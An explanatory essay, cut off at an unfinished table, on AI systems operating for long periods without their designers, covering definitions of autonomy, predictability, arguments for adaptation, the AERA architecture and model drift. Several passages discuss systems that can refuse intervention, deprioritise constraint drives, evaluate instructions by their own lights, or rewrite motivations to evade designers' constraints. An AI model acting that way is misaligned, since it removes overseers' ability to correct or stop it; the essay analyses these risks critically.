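# Long-term operation of AI systems without their designers, and what it does to predictability

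## What does it mean for an AI system to run without its designers?

In long-term autonomous operation, an AI system pursues assigned goals over an extended period without intervention from its designers. The designers are whoever can change the system's code, trained weights (the numbers that a machine-learning model acquires in training), standing instructions or tools. Operators run the released system from day to day and can start it, stop it or give it tasks, but they do not redesign it. Reprogramming, retraining and rewriting the instructions after release all count as designer intervention, but stopping the system does not. Operating without designers causes difficulty mainly where the surroundings change while the system works, because the designers' knowledge from the time of release gradually goes out of date.

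Once started, a washing machine runs to the end of its programme with nobody at the controls. *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (Thórisson and Helgasson, 2012) calls such a machine automatic, and suggests that the same word might apply to a car that drives itself from Boston to San Francisco. Its example of real autonomy is an imaginary exploration robot with sensors, motors, a body tough enough for the places it may go, some general knowledge and the goal of exploring, but no information about its particular mission. The robot may arrive on Mars or in the Sahara, where little changes, or in the Amazon jungle or the deep ocean, where a lot does. Its designers know neither where it will go nor how that place may change afterwards, so they can't specify everything it will do in advance, as a washing machine's designers can. The robot has to find out on the spot which of its moving parts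 work best on the terrain, and it can't find out everything by trial and error because some mistakes are irreversible.

### Four meanings of "autonomous"

People would ordinarily call both machines autonomous, because the word can mean at least four things: that a system has no operator at the controls, that its designers don't intervene, that it can adapt, or that it chooses its own goals.

Recent writing on AI agents mostly concerns their independence from the person operating them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. Much of this literature is about language-model agents, which are large language models that act through tools over many steps, usually with stored notes as memory. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying them, describes an autonomous agent as one that keeps information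 between interactions, makes plans of several steps, uses outside tools and acts without a human approving each step. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI, which stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently on the user's behalf, and Anthropic, which stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. None of these definitions mentions the designers' involvement, so an agent would still qualify if its company rewrote its instructions every night.

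Conversely, a remotely piloted aircraft that flew for ten years on unaltered software would have an operator at the controls throughout but no intervention from its designers. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independent monograph (Kriuk, 2026), uses a term closer to what matters here, "autonomy of adaptation", for a system's ability to adjust to a new task without a human redesigning, retuning or rebuilding it. Kriuk doubts that large language models have much of it, because someone still chooses the prompt template, the settings for further training and the documents to retrieve, so the human "has been moved, not removed". That is fair when a developer rewrites an agent's standing instructions, but it goes too far when a user types a request, since giving a system a task is the operator's job and doesn't change how the system works.

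Whether a system adapts does not necessarily depend on who is watching it. A fixed system keeps the same rules or parameters after release, although it may react to what it senses, like a lift that stops when something blocks its door. An adaptive system changes its own parameters, stored knowledge or methods. Either kind can run for years with or without help. Lassiter and Bent therefore list learning and adaptation separately from autonomy, and goal-directed behaviour separately from both.

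The oldest meaning of autonomy is choosing one's own goals, from the Greek for giving oneself the law. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) contrasts this with the usual meaning in AI, the absence of direct human intervention in real time. The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi drew a similar distinction in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), between executive autonomy, which concerns how to carry out a goal, and motivational autonomy, which concerns the goals themselves. Long-term autonomous operation, with its assigned goals, requires only executive autonomy, though a system that works for a year will have to set itself many intermediate goals.

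"Without intervention" is also ambiguous, because a system may not need intervention or may not allow it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework for agents, makes a related distinction. It rates agents on what an organisation authorises them to do rather than what they are technically able to do, so a very capable agent can be at the lowest of its five levels and a mediocre one at the highest. At the highest level, humans approve a policy and its boundaries beforehand, and the agents then decide and act with no supervision of individual steps and no routine way of reversing them.

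A system may run untouched for a year because nothing went wrong, even though its designers could have stepped in on any day. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes control as the ability to stop a system, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour at any time. A system that needs no help can remain under control in this sense. Control is lost when nobody can reach the system or when the system can refuse intervention. Thórisson and Helgasson describe something close to the second case in a reply to their critics, published in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy: Commentary and Response*, edited by Duch, Tan and Franklin (2012). Full autonomy, they write, means that a system makes its own goals and decides in each case whether to accept a goal from somebody else.

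### Definitions from robotics and control engineering

The clause about time has a well-known source in robotics. In *Autonomy and Control in Animals and Robots*, the opening chapter of the 2005 textbook *Autonomous Robots*, George Bekey applies the word "autonomy" to systems that can operate in the real world with no external control "for extended periods of time". Bekey's model is living things, which keep themselves going in changing surroundings and adapt within limits. The definition excludes objects such as rocks, which persist without control but don't operate.

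Bekey doesn't say how long "extended" is, and probably no single figure would suit every system, since a week is a long time for a program that trades shares but a short one for a weather buoy. The relevant measure is how much of the world changes in that time. Bekey partly acknowledges this by remarking that the robots of the day could already do useful work for long periods if the environment was stable enough. The definition also leaves the goal open, so a machine that spent a year doing something nobody wanted would still meet it. The function a system performs may be the one its maker intended or what Bekey calls "an unexpected, emergent behavior", which Bekey expected to become more common as systems grew more complex.

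Thórisson and Helgasson describe an autonomous system as one that performs tasks in an environment, meets unforeseen variations in both the tasks and the environment, and gets better at its high-level goals through automatic learning. They derive four themes from the exploration robot and use them to compare existing designs. Realtime operation means keeping pace with events outside the machine, so that it responds to a threat before the threat does damage. Resource management means deciding how to allocate limited energy, computation and time, because a robot in a jungle takes in far more data than it can process. Learning means improving with experience. Meta-learning means improving the learning itself, through changes the system makes to its own inner workings.

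By this measure, the designs that existed in 2012 did poorly. Soar, a general problem-solving architecture then about thirty years old, could learn but failed on the other three themes. Ymir, a design for robots and animated characters that converse face to face, handled time well, managed its resources crudely, learned only through add-on modules and had no meta-learning. Thórisson and Helgasson call classical systems of this sort "sophisticated thermostats". The scheme does not depend on these assessments, which are now old.

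The definition's weakness here is that it requires learning. A fixed controller that ran a pumping station for twenty years without its designers would count as merely automatic, however varied the weather it coped with. The robot example also assumes isolation. Nikolaos Mavridis, one of the commentators in Duch and colleagues, asks why a machine should have to manage alone when it could draw on people and networks around it. Thórisson and Helgasson accept this as an extension of their view. For a question about designers, it is more than an extension, because a robot that asks a passer-by for directions gets help without being redesigned.

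The control theorist Panos Antsaklis takes the opposite course and keeps learning, sensing and every other means out of the definition. Antsaklis (2020), in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, ties the word to particular goals and particular uncertainties: a system counts as autonomous if it can reach every one of the goals without outside help, even when all the uncertainties are present. Uncertainty is essential to the idea. With perfect knowledge of the system and its surroundings, designers could program every action ahead of time, which is roughly the washing machine's situation. The level of autonomy *L* is then a product:

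*L* = *G* × *U*

where *G* measures the goals (their number, difficulty and importance) and *U* measures the uncertainties under which the system still attains them (their size, frequency and number). Antsaklis gives a second version in terms of *I*, a measure of the outside interventions that the system needs. On the assumption that needed intervention is inversely proportional to tolerable uncertainty, so that *I* × *U* = 1, the level becomes *L* = *G* / *I*.

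Antsaklis applies this to the car industry's scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5. The goal at every level is to drive as well as a human under normal road conditions, so *G* is always 10. At level 0, the system copes with almost no uncertainty by itself, so *U* is 0.1 and *L* is 1. At level 5, *U* is 10 and *L* is 100. The help required, *I*, falls a hundredfold, from 10 to 0.1. Household thermostats are another example. Residents change the setting on a simple thermostat whenever they go out or go to bed. A smart one with occupancy sensors reaches the same comfort with less of their attention, so it has the higher level.

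This is a sensible way to rank two systems with the same goals. If their goals differ, the score means little without a common unit, and Antsaklis admits that the comparison becomes more complex. A system with *G* = 10 and *U* = 1 scores the same as one with *G* = 1 and *U* = 10, although the first does many things under little uncertainty and the second does one thing under a lot of it. Two gaps in the formula matter more for long-term operation. First, it leaves out time. Antsaklis assumes in the text that the system can repeat its performance over extended periods, but *L* is the same whether the system runs for a day or a decade. Second, it combines every kind of help in *I*, so a driver who takes the wheel and an engineer who replaces the steering software both add to it.

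Objecting to Thórisson and Helgasson in the 2012 commentaries, Castelfranchi argues that autonomy is a relation. A system is autonomous from somebody or something, and in some matters but not others. It can depend on its user for permission and on nobody for planning. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, say more exactly that an agent is autonomous from others with respect to a particular resource it needs and a particular goal, and that where it is not autonomous it is dependent. Thórisson and Helgasson replied that finer distinctions would distract from a first comparison of architectures, and that they meant autonomy "from the designer/operator point of view". That phrase combines the designer and the operator, whom Castelfranchi wanted to separate. Thórisson and Helgasson's own robot finds its way independently of its designers, but it depends on them for its goal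 and depends wholly on them for a body that can withstand the pressure of the deep ocean.

Hernández, Sanz and López (2008) also treat autonomy as relative in *Consciousness in Cognitive Architectures*, but from an engineering perspective. A machine that could achieve anything anywhere would need unlimited resources, so the problem of building an autonomous system always depends on the system, the task and the environment together. They define autonomy as behaving independently while pursuing objectives that somebody commanded. They want it bounded, so that the system is free to act and adapt only within constraints imposed by its design.

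They also divide uncertainty into two kinds, which Antsaklis's single measure does not. Intensive uncertainty is a matter of degree, like the small deviations that a walking robot corrects to keep its balance. Qualitative uncertainty is an event that changes the situation, as when the same robot steps on a ball. Ordinary feedback handles the deviations, but to deal with the ball, the system has to interpret what has happened in light of its objectives. Some uncertainty also comes from within, since a large control system can behave in ways that its designers did not foresee. The triad describes a problem at one moment, but any of its three terms may change over months as parts wear, seasons pass, and the operator finds a new use for the machine.

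### What can change after release

Drift is gradual change over time. The environment drifts when, for instance, customers' habits shift away from the data on which a company trained its model, and the system drifts when small changes to it accumulate. The four main parts of the system that can change are, from least to most far-reaching, its stored notes, its parameters, its methods and the process by which it learns.

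A simple thermostat ranks below everything on this list. It switches the heating on and off all winter in response to the temperature, but its rule for doing so never changes, and a resident who turns the dial is giving it an operator's instruction. A smart thermostat may be just as fixed. Its sensors and built-in model of when people feel cold improve its reactions, but it is adaptive only if it revises that model.

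A language model with a notebook is on the first step. Its weights are frozen, so the same input still gives the same range of outputs as on the day of release. But the input now includes the agent's notes, so the system as a whole is not fixed. After six months of notes, the agent may respond to a request quite differently.

A model that retrains itself on incoming data changes its parameters. An older, simpler example is the model-reference adaptive controller, which compares how equipment responds with a description of how it should respond, and uses the difference to adjust the numbers in its control rule. Hernández and colleagues point out that the controller holds information about the equipment but none about itself, so it cannot correct a fault in its own workings. The form of the control rule stays as the designers wrote it. In the self-retraining model, the retraining procedure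 also stays as designed, including the choice of what counts as an error.

Some systems can also develop new methods while running. When Soar lacks the knowledge to choose its next step, it sets up a subgoal, searches for a solution, and may then compress that solution into a new rule that it can apply directly next time. Soar gains rules with experience, but the mechanism that makes them does not change, so Thórisson and Helgasson credit it with learning but not meta-learning. They report that a later architecture, AERA, does change its own operation and structure while running, and can simulate and evaluate the effects of a change before making it. Kriuk calls for a comparable ability, structural adaptation, and observes that large language models lack it. A transformer, the standard design for such models, does not turn into a decision tree when it is given a problem better suited to one.

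Self-evolving agents, which are language-model agents that update their own memory, tools, workflow or weights from experience, can occupy several steps at once. The steps are also harder to order than they look. Pei Wang, another of the commentators in Duch and colleagues, notes that one system may have an inference rule built into its machinery while another stores the same rule as knowledge. Changing the rule would be meta-learning in the first system and ordinary learning in the second, though the effect is the same. Similarly, a language-model agent's notes can contain instructions. If an agent rereads a file every morning, adding the line "Check the backup before deleting anything" gives it a new method. The list therefore ranks what a system can change, but it is a poor guide to how much the system's behaviour will change as a result.

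Wang adds that every system, however autonomous, needs an "invariant core". Thórisson and Helgasson agree, at least about some low-level operating principles, and give predictability as their reason.

### Predictability

Calling a system predictable means very little without specifying who is predicting what, in how much detail, and how far ahead.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* bases its account on "validity indicators", which are measurable results such as performance or safety. Passengers in a self-driving car about to drive into foggy mountains want to know whether they will arrive safely. They don't need a prediction of every turn of the wheel. A firm that buys an AI assistant for its programmers may want to know how many hours it will save over the next six months, which is a different indicator over a much longer period.

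How much detail one needs depends on the decision. The same work describes six hypothetical driving systems that all average 62.5% success. One fails more as the road gets more winding, so a one-variable formula predicts its results well. The failures of two others seem to follow no simple pattern. The average might be enough for the owner of a large fleet, but it does not help a driver decide whether to set out tonight.

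It is easy to overlook who is doing the predicting. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) develops a questionnaire to measure how far users feel able to predict a system, starting from interviews with 20 online workers. One participant expected a system to become more predictable as they gained experience with it; another questioned the point of having a system that was too predictable. Users who feel able to predict an adaptive system could easily be wrong, because their experience is of the system as it used to be. Hernández and colleagues apply a much stricter standard to safety-critical machinery, a guarantee before operation begins that behaviour will stay within safe limits. They concede that the probabilistic methods common in AI make such a guarantee hard to give.

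Designers have to forecast a system's behavior further ahead than operators do. An operator can use what the system did yesterday to forecast what it will do tomorrow, and correct the forecast the day after. Designers who intend to leave a system alone for a year must forecast at release how it will behave in surroundings they have not seen. If the system adapts, they must also forecast the behavior of a version that does not exist yet.

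Predictability of behaviour is how well someone can say in advance which actions a system will take, and predictability of outcome is how well they can say whether its results will stay acceptable, whatever actions it takes. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue, the example in *Vingean uncertainty*, could not predict its moves but knew that it would steer towards winning positions, so its outcome was much more predictable than its behaviour. Chess is a favourable example, because the rules don't change during a game and nobody disputes who won. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies this idea to systems that modify their own code or build their successors. Whoever approves the design of such a system must do so without knowing exactly what it will later sense, what internal state it will be in, or what it will do.

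## Why build systems that need no help from their designers?

Designers need good reasons to approve a system without knowing what it will do and then leave it alone. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, formally require independence from designers. Their system must operate for as long as its mission lasts, with no intervention from its designers once it leaves the lab, so it should be able to adapt to changes in its environment on its own.

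A system that runs without its designers' help is not necessarily adaptive, since fixed and adaptive systems can both run with or without help. Of the five common arguments for independence from designers, some support leaving a system unattended and others support letting it adapt. It is easy to mistake one conclusion for the other.

### Distance

Radio signals travel at about 300,000 kilometres a second. Mars is between roughly 55 million and 400 million kilometres away, so a signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to get there, and a reply takes as long to come back. A rover moving at four centimetres a second covers about 100 metres in the 44 minutes of the longest exchange. If there is a ditch in those 100 metres, the rover has to detect it and stop by itself.

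A system must respond alone when an event calls for a response sooner than help can arrive. Distance is only one cause. Hernández and colleagues give speed as a technical reason for automating industrial plants, because some processes run too fast for people to control.

The argument is sound, but it is mostly about operators. Help arrives 2*d* + *h* after the event, where *d* is the one-way signal delay and *h* is the time people need to work out what to do. An operator with a joystick may need only seconds, so for a rover on Mars nearly all of the wait is signal delay. Designers who have to diagnose a fault, rewrite the software and test it may need weeks, so a 44-minute round trip for the signal hardly matters. Engineers have reprogrammed the Voyager 1 probe from more than 20 light-hours away. Distance rules out help from designers only if contact fails altogether. Otherwise the main delay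 is the time they take to do the work, which would be just as long for a machine in the next building. The argument also doesn't show that the system must adapt, since a fixed rule about ditches would save the rover.

### Cost and complexity

In 2001, IBM's manifesto *Autonomic Computing* named complexity as the computing industry's most important challenge. Some operating environments already had more than 30 million lines of code, written by over 4,000 programmers. IBM thought a billion people and millions of businesses could be online within a decade, and cited estimates that supporting them would take more than 200 million IT workers. Even with enough workers, it argued, computing was outgrowing people's ability to manage it. IBM proposed autonomic computing, named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and temperature without conscious effort. Computers would manage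 themselves according to policies set by people.

IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) developed the idea in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, which describes systems that configure themselves, tune their own settings, repair their own faults and defend themselves against attack. Each component has an "autonomic manager", a program that monitors the component and its surroundings, analyses the data, plans a response and carries it out.

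In one of their examples, an accounting system installs an upgrade made up of five new modules. Minutes later, it detects faulty output from three of them in tests and goes back to the old version. It then uses log files and a record of which modules depend on which to identify the module at fault, and sends a report to a software developer, who repairs the module for a future upgrade.

Autonomic computing takes over much of what administrators do, including some work that counts as designer intervention, such as reconfiguring a database. But even in the ideal version, repairs still depend on designers, because programmers write the patches and the system only finds, installs and tests them.

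The argument for such systems is that there are too few people to manage systems this complex, and unmanaged systems fail, so the systems must manage themselves. Kephart and Chess call this the "only option remaining", but the premises don't establish that, because companies could also build simpler systems, or fewer of them. IBM itself acknowledged the paradox that making computing simpler for people would mean creating more complex systems. Lower costs make self-management useful, perhaps very useful, but not necessary.

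IBM's favourite precedent, AT&T's introduction of automatic switching in the 1920s, also supports a more modest goal than building systems that need no help from their designers. Automatic exchanges replaced switchboard operators, so the telephone network could grow without outpacing the supply of them. But the exchanges followed fixed rules and did not adapt, and they still depended on their designers and on engineers for maintenance.

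Such systems also have drawbacks. Kephart and Chess expect autonomic systems to reduce human error overall, but to magnify any mistake people make in specifying goals and to make such mistakes hard to trace. IBM imagined a company telling its computers to watch competitors and adjust prices wherever the competitors were winning. If a retailer gave that instruction but forgot to set a minimum price, the system might apply that one small mistake to every product in every branch.

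Kephart and Chess also point out that a collection of components can become unstable when many of them adapt at once. Each component is part of the others' environment, so that environment keeps changing even if nothing outside the collection does.

### Conditions that nobody foresaw

During the 2011 tsunami in Japan, motorists who saw the wave coming made U-turns and drove away. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, use the scene to ask whether engineers can prepare an autonomous vehicle for everything it may meet. They think not, and give five reasons:

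- People will invent new objects and systems after the vehicle is on the road.
- Developers with limited time and money deliberately ignore some unlikely events.
- Customers will use a successful product in places that the developers don't know.
- A rich environment has exponentially many combinations of conditions, more than any testing tool can analyse.
- Attackers look for exactly those weaknesses that the developers did not expect.

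Hernández and colleagues conclude from the same difficulty that adaptation has to move from the construction phase into operation, and that responsibility for correct operation has to move to the system itself. By responsibility they mean an engineering task, not legal liability. Writing a rule for every situation produces enormous programs, and the designers still cannot anticipate every case, so they can't guarantee that a complex controller will operate correctly. Besides the controlled machinery, the code that supports the controller and connects it to other systems can also fail. Hernández and colleagues estimate that in simple cases the controller proper makes up less than 1% of the code.

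But a system can cope with conditions for which nobody specifically prepared it. A thermostat responds sensibly to temperatures that nobody listed, because its rule covers them all. Marron and colleagues propose similarly general rules for vehicles, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". For a car on a highway that means reducing speed, and for a delivery vehicle in a factory yard it may mean stopping at once. If a large unknown object blocks the way, the vehicle can nudge it to find out whether it is an empty cardboard box. It can also ask a person for help, let a control centre take over, or carry a printed sticker that tells passers-by whom to call. None of this requires the system to change its own rules or parameters, although Marron and colleagues recommend learning as well. Developers can also send updates, though owners may not install them.

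General rules have limits too. A car that slowed down because it couldn't interpret a wall of water would be doing the wrong thing. Marron and colleagues have another rule for that case, to get away from danger, but it helps only if the car classifies the wave as dangerous. Otherwise, the designers would still need to have foreseen something like a tsunami.

For systems that learn from data, the equivalent of a general rule is broader training. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that more data can't solve the problem, because real life always produces unseen cases and keeps changing. The first reason is weaker, since a well-trained model may handle a new case that is close enough to the old ones. The second is stronger, because no data set that a company collects before release can contain next year's prices. A fixed system can still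 look up those prices, just as one of the cars in Japan might have picked up a tsunami warning, but it can't learn a skill that its designers left out.

Unforeseen conditions are a reason to prefer adaptive systems over a fixed list of cases, but an ordinary adaptive system still relies on its designers' foresight about what to measure and what to adjust. Dusparic and Cardozo (2021), in *Adaptation to Unknown Situations as the Holy Grail of Learning-Based Self-Adaptive Systems*, separate "known unknowns" from "unknown unknowns". A known unknown is a situation that a system has not met but has some means of handling, perhaps by learning or by calling a person. An unknown unknown is one that neither the system nor its designers foresaw. To handle it, a system may first have to discover what to pay attention to. If its designers never thought that weather mattered, it may have no way of representing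 rain, however well it learns from the things it does record. Dusparic and Cardozo regard handling unknown unknowns as an unsolved research problem.

### General intelligence

Pei Wang defines intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and limited resources. Nivel and colleagues adopt this definition and rank learning systems by how much they can learn. The simplest system learns from a handful of inputs to do one task that its designers chose, in surroundings that don't change. A better one could learn a single complex task, such as assembling furniture, whose features nobody knew before release. More capable systems learn several such tasks, then learn them in different situations, and finally in a wide range of environments. Designers cannot supply all the knowledge these more capable systems need, so the systems have to acquire it themselves. If a system needs its designers'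 help with each new task, much of the intelligence involved is theirs, and the system is not generally intelligent.

This is a reasonable point about what to call generally intelligent, but it is a reason to build something only for people who already want general intelligence. Someone who needs clean floors may be happy with a machine that does nothing else, even if its manufacturer has to design a different one for windows.

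Large language models have also weakened the link between generality and learning on the job. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, say that training on human data has given these models "a sweeping level of generality", from poetry to physics. One model with frozen weights can do work that would have needed many separate programs in 2013. Its designers helped beforehand, by training it, so users don't need their help with each new task. Wang could reply that a frozen model is skilled but not intelligent, because it doesn't adapt. That reply concerns the meaning of "intelligent" and leaves open whether anyone should build a system that does without its designers.

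Generality also differs from endurance. Nivel and colleagues rightly list long-term operation and independence from any particular task as separate requirements, since a system could handle many kinds of task but run for only an afternoon, or run for twenty years on a single kind.

### Learning from experience

Children learn by watching, by trying things out and by listening, and they switch between these without anyone's help. Dupoux and colleagues contrast this with AI models, which they say learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. If the world no longer matches the training data, human experts have to collect new data and build a new model, so learning is "outsourced" to them. Dupoux and colleagues propose a system with three parts: System A learns by observation, System B learns by acting, and System M decides when to use each and which data to learn from. System M would do what research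 engineers now do by hand, so the proposal would remove designers from the process of learning.

Dupoux and colleagues mainly want AI systems to be reliable in the real world. Silver and Sutton are more interested in how capable these systems could become, and expect agents to reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), Silver and Sutton object that language models work in short episodes and carry over little or nothing from one to the next, which makes it hard to adapt as the environment changes. They want agents to have a continuous stream of experience over a long period, as people do. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* pointed to early signs of this in systems with memory and with very long context windows (a context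 window is the amount of text a model can take in at once).

The common argument is that important information keeps appearing after release, that the system is well placed to collect it, and that a system that can learn from it will do better than one that can't. A deployed model's weights store essentially none of this new information, but an agent that keeps notes can store some of it.

Learning on the job can also be slow and lead to mistakes. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that learning from action often takes a great many attempts, even for simple tasks, and needs a well-specified measure of success, which is rarely available outside artificial settings. Dusparic and Cardozo warn that performance could suffer if a system learns new behaviour from scratch while it is running. For example, a delivery robot that learns by trial and error how to hold a parcel will drop some of its customers'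 parcels.

One system's experience can be used to improve others. A company can collect recordings from a thousand robots, retrain one model on them, test it and send it back to all the robots. This requires regular intervention by the designers, is slower than letting each robot learn on the spot, and doesn't help a robot that has lost contact. But it lets people examine the new version before anyone depends on it.

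### Bounded autonomy

Distance and cost are reasons to leave a system unattended. Unforeseen conditions and the value of experience are reasons to let it adapt, and so is general intelligence if one accepts Wang's definition. The case for a system that adapts without its designers needs a reason of each kind: people can't reach the system in time or can't afford to look after it, and its surroundings change too much for the rules it had at release. Thórisson and Helgasson's exploration robot would qualify. An office assistant running on its maker's servers probably would not, except for cost reasons, because the maker can update it at any time.

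Even where there is a good case for autonomy, engineers don't necessarily want as much of it as they can get. Hernández and colleagues joke that production and automation engineers both dream of a plant that works alone, and that neither can have it. In practice, engineers want "made-to-fit" autonomy, enough for a particular task in a particular environment, because anything more may be too difficult or not worth paying for. They also want it to be bounded, for reasons of trust. Hernández and colleagues argue that a fully autonomous plant would follow its own objectives instead of its owner's.

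That last argument applies to a system that chooses its own goals, not to a plant that runs for ten years without a software engineer and keeps making what its owner ordered. The two concerns are connected only if a system that keeps changing its methods may end up changing its goals too, which is a separate question about learning. Dusparic and Cardozo suggest that designers could specify, for each goal, whether the system may modify it. A system that couldn't reach a protected goal would report which results it could achieve and leave the choice to a person. They also think that encoding ethical principles should take priority over enabling systems to direct themselves in all circumstances.

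But designers who can't foresee every condition also can't foresee when a bound will be a mistake. Marron and colleagues observe that constraints imposed at design time often make unexpected events difficult to handle, and that many real-life constraints can bend. They would let systems negotiate with the people and machines around them. For example, if a car must never cross a solid white line and a fallen tree is blocking its lane, it will wait until someone moves the tree. Letting a chemical plant's control system negotiate the plant's pressure limit would be much more worrying than letting the car cross the line. How firm a bound should be depends on whether keeping it wrongly or breaking it wrongly would do more harm, and the answer will differ between bounds within the same system.

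Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the more control users hand over to an agent, the greater the risks to people. Their objection is to losing human control, so it applies less clearly to a system whose designers are absent but whose operators can still stop it. Rising risk means that each increase in autonomy needs a larger benefit to be worthwhile, but it justifies a ban on full autonomy only if no benefit could be large enough. That is easy to believe for an agent with access to people's bank accounts, but harder to believe for a probe on another planet, where supervision may be impossible and there is nobody nearby to harm.

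### AERA, an attempt to meet the requirement

Nivel and colleagues tried to build what they had specified. Their design, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture (AERA), is for systems that would eventually control machinery such as robots, cars and power grids. They exclude missions that require strict determinism, because an AERA system may learn something between two encounters with the same situation and act differently the second time. They still expect it to achieve its goals consistently and within its constraints, so they hope its outcomes will remain predictable even though its behaviour is less so.

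The designers supply a small "seed". It contains drives, which are permanent top-level goals such as "keep operating successfully". No sensor can detect success in general, so the designers also write a few top-level models that connect each drive to something observable, perhaps a reward from the owner. For the first experiment, the seed also included commands to move a hand, grab, release and point; categories such as colour and type of object; and models of what the commands do.

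From there, the system is meant to write most of its own knowledge. A model in AERA is a small piece of code that links two patterns, A and B. When the system observes A, it predicts that B will follow. When B is a goal, the system makes A a subgoal. Thousands of these models can form chains from the drives down to individual commands.

The system learns when a prediction fails or a goal succeeds unexpectedly. It searches its recent inputs for earlier events that might explain the surprise, and builds new models from them. These models are guesses, since one event coming before another is weak evidence that it was the cause. Nivel and colleagues give the example of a system that has to find a bus to Reykjavik University. It observes two yellow buses on line 19, with different number plates, that go there, and yellow buses on lines 14 and 15 that don't. It can then form a condition that fits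 both successes, a yellow bus on line 19 with any number plate. The colour stays in the condition because both successful buses were yellow.

Each model has a reliability score:

*R* = *e*⁺ / (*e* + 1)

where *e* is the number of times that the model has made a prediction and *e*⁺ is the number of times that it was right. The added 1 holds back newcomers. One correct prediction out of one gives a score of 0.5, whereas 90 out of 100 gives 0.89. The system gives priority to its more reliable models. If a model's score falls below a threshold, the system takes it out of service but goes on checking its predictions silently, so the model can return if conditions change back. Below a lower threshold, the system deletes it.

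This scoring lets a model with a long record of success keep a high score after the environment changes and the model stops working. A model that was right 900 times out of 1,000 has a score of 0.90, and after 100 failures in a row it still has 0.82. Nivel and colleagues noticed this problem, so AERA uses a temporary score based on a fixed amount of evidence, instead of the full record, when it decides whether to withdraw or restore a model.

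AERA never proves that a change is an improvement. One of its designers, Jürgen Schmidhuber, had earlier proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after such a proof, but nobody had built one. Nivel and colleagues say that AERA needs no protection against destructive rewriting, because its changes are small, new models start with low scores, and it removes models only after they have produced bad results. That is reassuring if bad results do little harm, but if one bad result would destroy the machine, finding the responsible model afterwards would be too late.

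"Bounded" in the title means that the system is limited by its mission's goals and constraints, and by its computing power, time, memory and knowledge. The architecture also prevents the system from rewriting some of its parts, including the executive, which runs the models, and the management of motivations. If the system could rewrite its motivations, it might evade its designers' constraints.

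Protecting a constraint from rewriting doesn't make it a firm limit, however, because an overloaded AERA system can still postpone it. Drives can express constraints as well as goals, and when resources are short the system can lower the priority of some drives, which delays or cancels the subgoals that follow from them. Nivel and colleagues want this flexibility so that the system can concentrate on its most important tasks. They also say that no outside operator can control the system directly. It takes only indirect instruction, which it evaluates in light of its own knowledge, "like a human would". Anyone who wanted a dependable off switch would have to build one that doesn't rely on the system's drives or on how it evaluates instructions.

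In the demonstrations, an AERA system watched two people interview each other through avatars in a virtual room, and then took the place of one of them. The first interview consisted of requests to move coloured blocks. After watching for about two and a half minutes, or 17 turns, the system could play either role without errors. The second was a conversation about recycling six objects, including a glass bottle and a newspaper. It had a vocabulary of 100 words, and the system was given no grammar. After watching for about 20 hours, or 8,000 turns, the system again made no errors. It had never seen anyone deliberately give long answers to the first questions, but when the person it was interviewing did this, it interrupted because it predicted that the interview would run over time.

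The system learned a lot from a small seed, but this is thin evidence of long-term operation. In the second experiment, the recorded performances lasted tens of minutes in each role, the system's partner was one of the people it had been watching, and the task stayed the same. The designers also helped between the experiments by adding models to the seed that rewarded the interviewer for getting the other person to speak and the interviewee for speaking. And because only surprises trigger learning, the system couldn't set out to fill gaps in its knowledge. Nivel and colleagues had tried "motor babbling", in which a machine makes exploratory movements to learn their effects, but they had to supply its goals by hand at well-chosen moments, so they left it out of the demonstrations.

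## What is traded when a system adapts to change?

AERA revises its knowledge whenever a prediction fails, so its designers can't predict at release what it will know a year later. The designers of a fixed system can predict this, but the system's knowledge becomes less accurate as the world changes. The size of each drawback depends on how fast the world changes and how well the system can measure the change.

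### How a fixed system goes out of date

The environment can drift away from a model in two ways, which *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* calls dataset drift and concept drift. In dataset drift, the inputs change, as when a hospital buys new laboratory instruments and its test results shift. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and right answers changes, as when doctors adopt new treatment guidelines and the same test results now point to a different outcome. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a survey, instead uses "concept drift" for both kinds and distinguishes "virtual" from "real" drift. It also classifies drift by its course over time as abrupt, gradual, incremental or recurring.

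The choice of repair depends on whether only the inputs have shifted or the monitored system itself has changed. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) describes a detector that raises an alarm when an industrial test plant behaves abnormally. On data from 2017, a version trained on data from 2015 raised about three or four false alarms an hour, too many for practical use. Adjusting the alarm threshold can help when only the inputs have shifted. Here it didn't help enough, which suggests that the plant's configuration had changed, and retraining was more reliable. A system operating without its designers has to retrain itself or keep running without retraining.

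The most detailed recent measurements come from medicine. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which they made about 1.8 million predictions. System A estimated an inpatient's risk of needing intensive care within 24 hours, and System B estimated the risk of sepsis. System C supported diagnosis in outpatient clinics. System D used CT and MR scans to estimate the risk of a bad outcome within 30 days. Nobody changed the systems' parameters, decision thresholds or intended use during the study.

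Kopanitsa tracked two measures of quality. AUROC is the chance that a system gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The calibration slope compares stated risks with what happened. Its ideal value is 1, and a lower value means the stated risks are too extreme.

| System | AUROC before release | AUROC from month 6 | Slope before release | Slope from month 6 |
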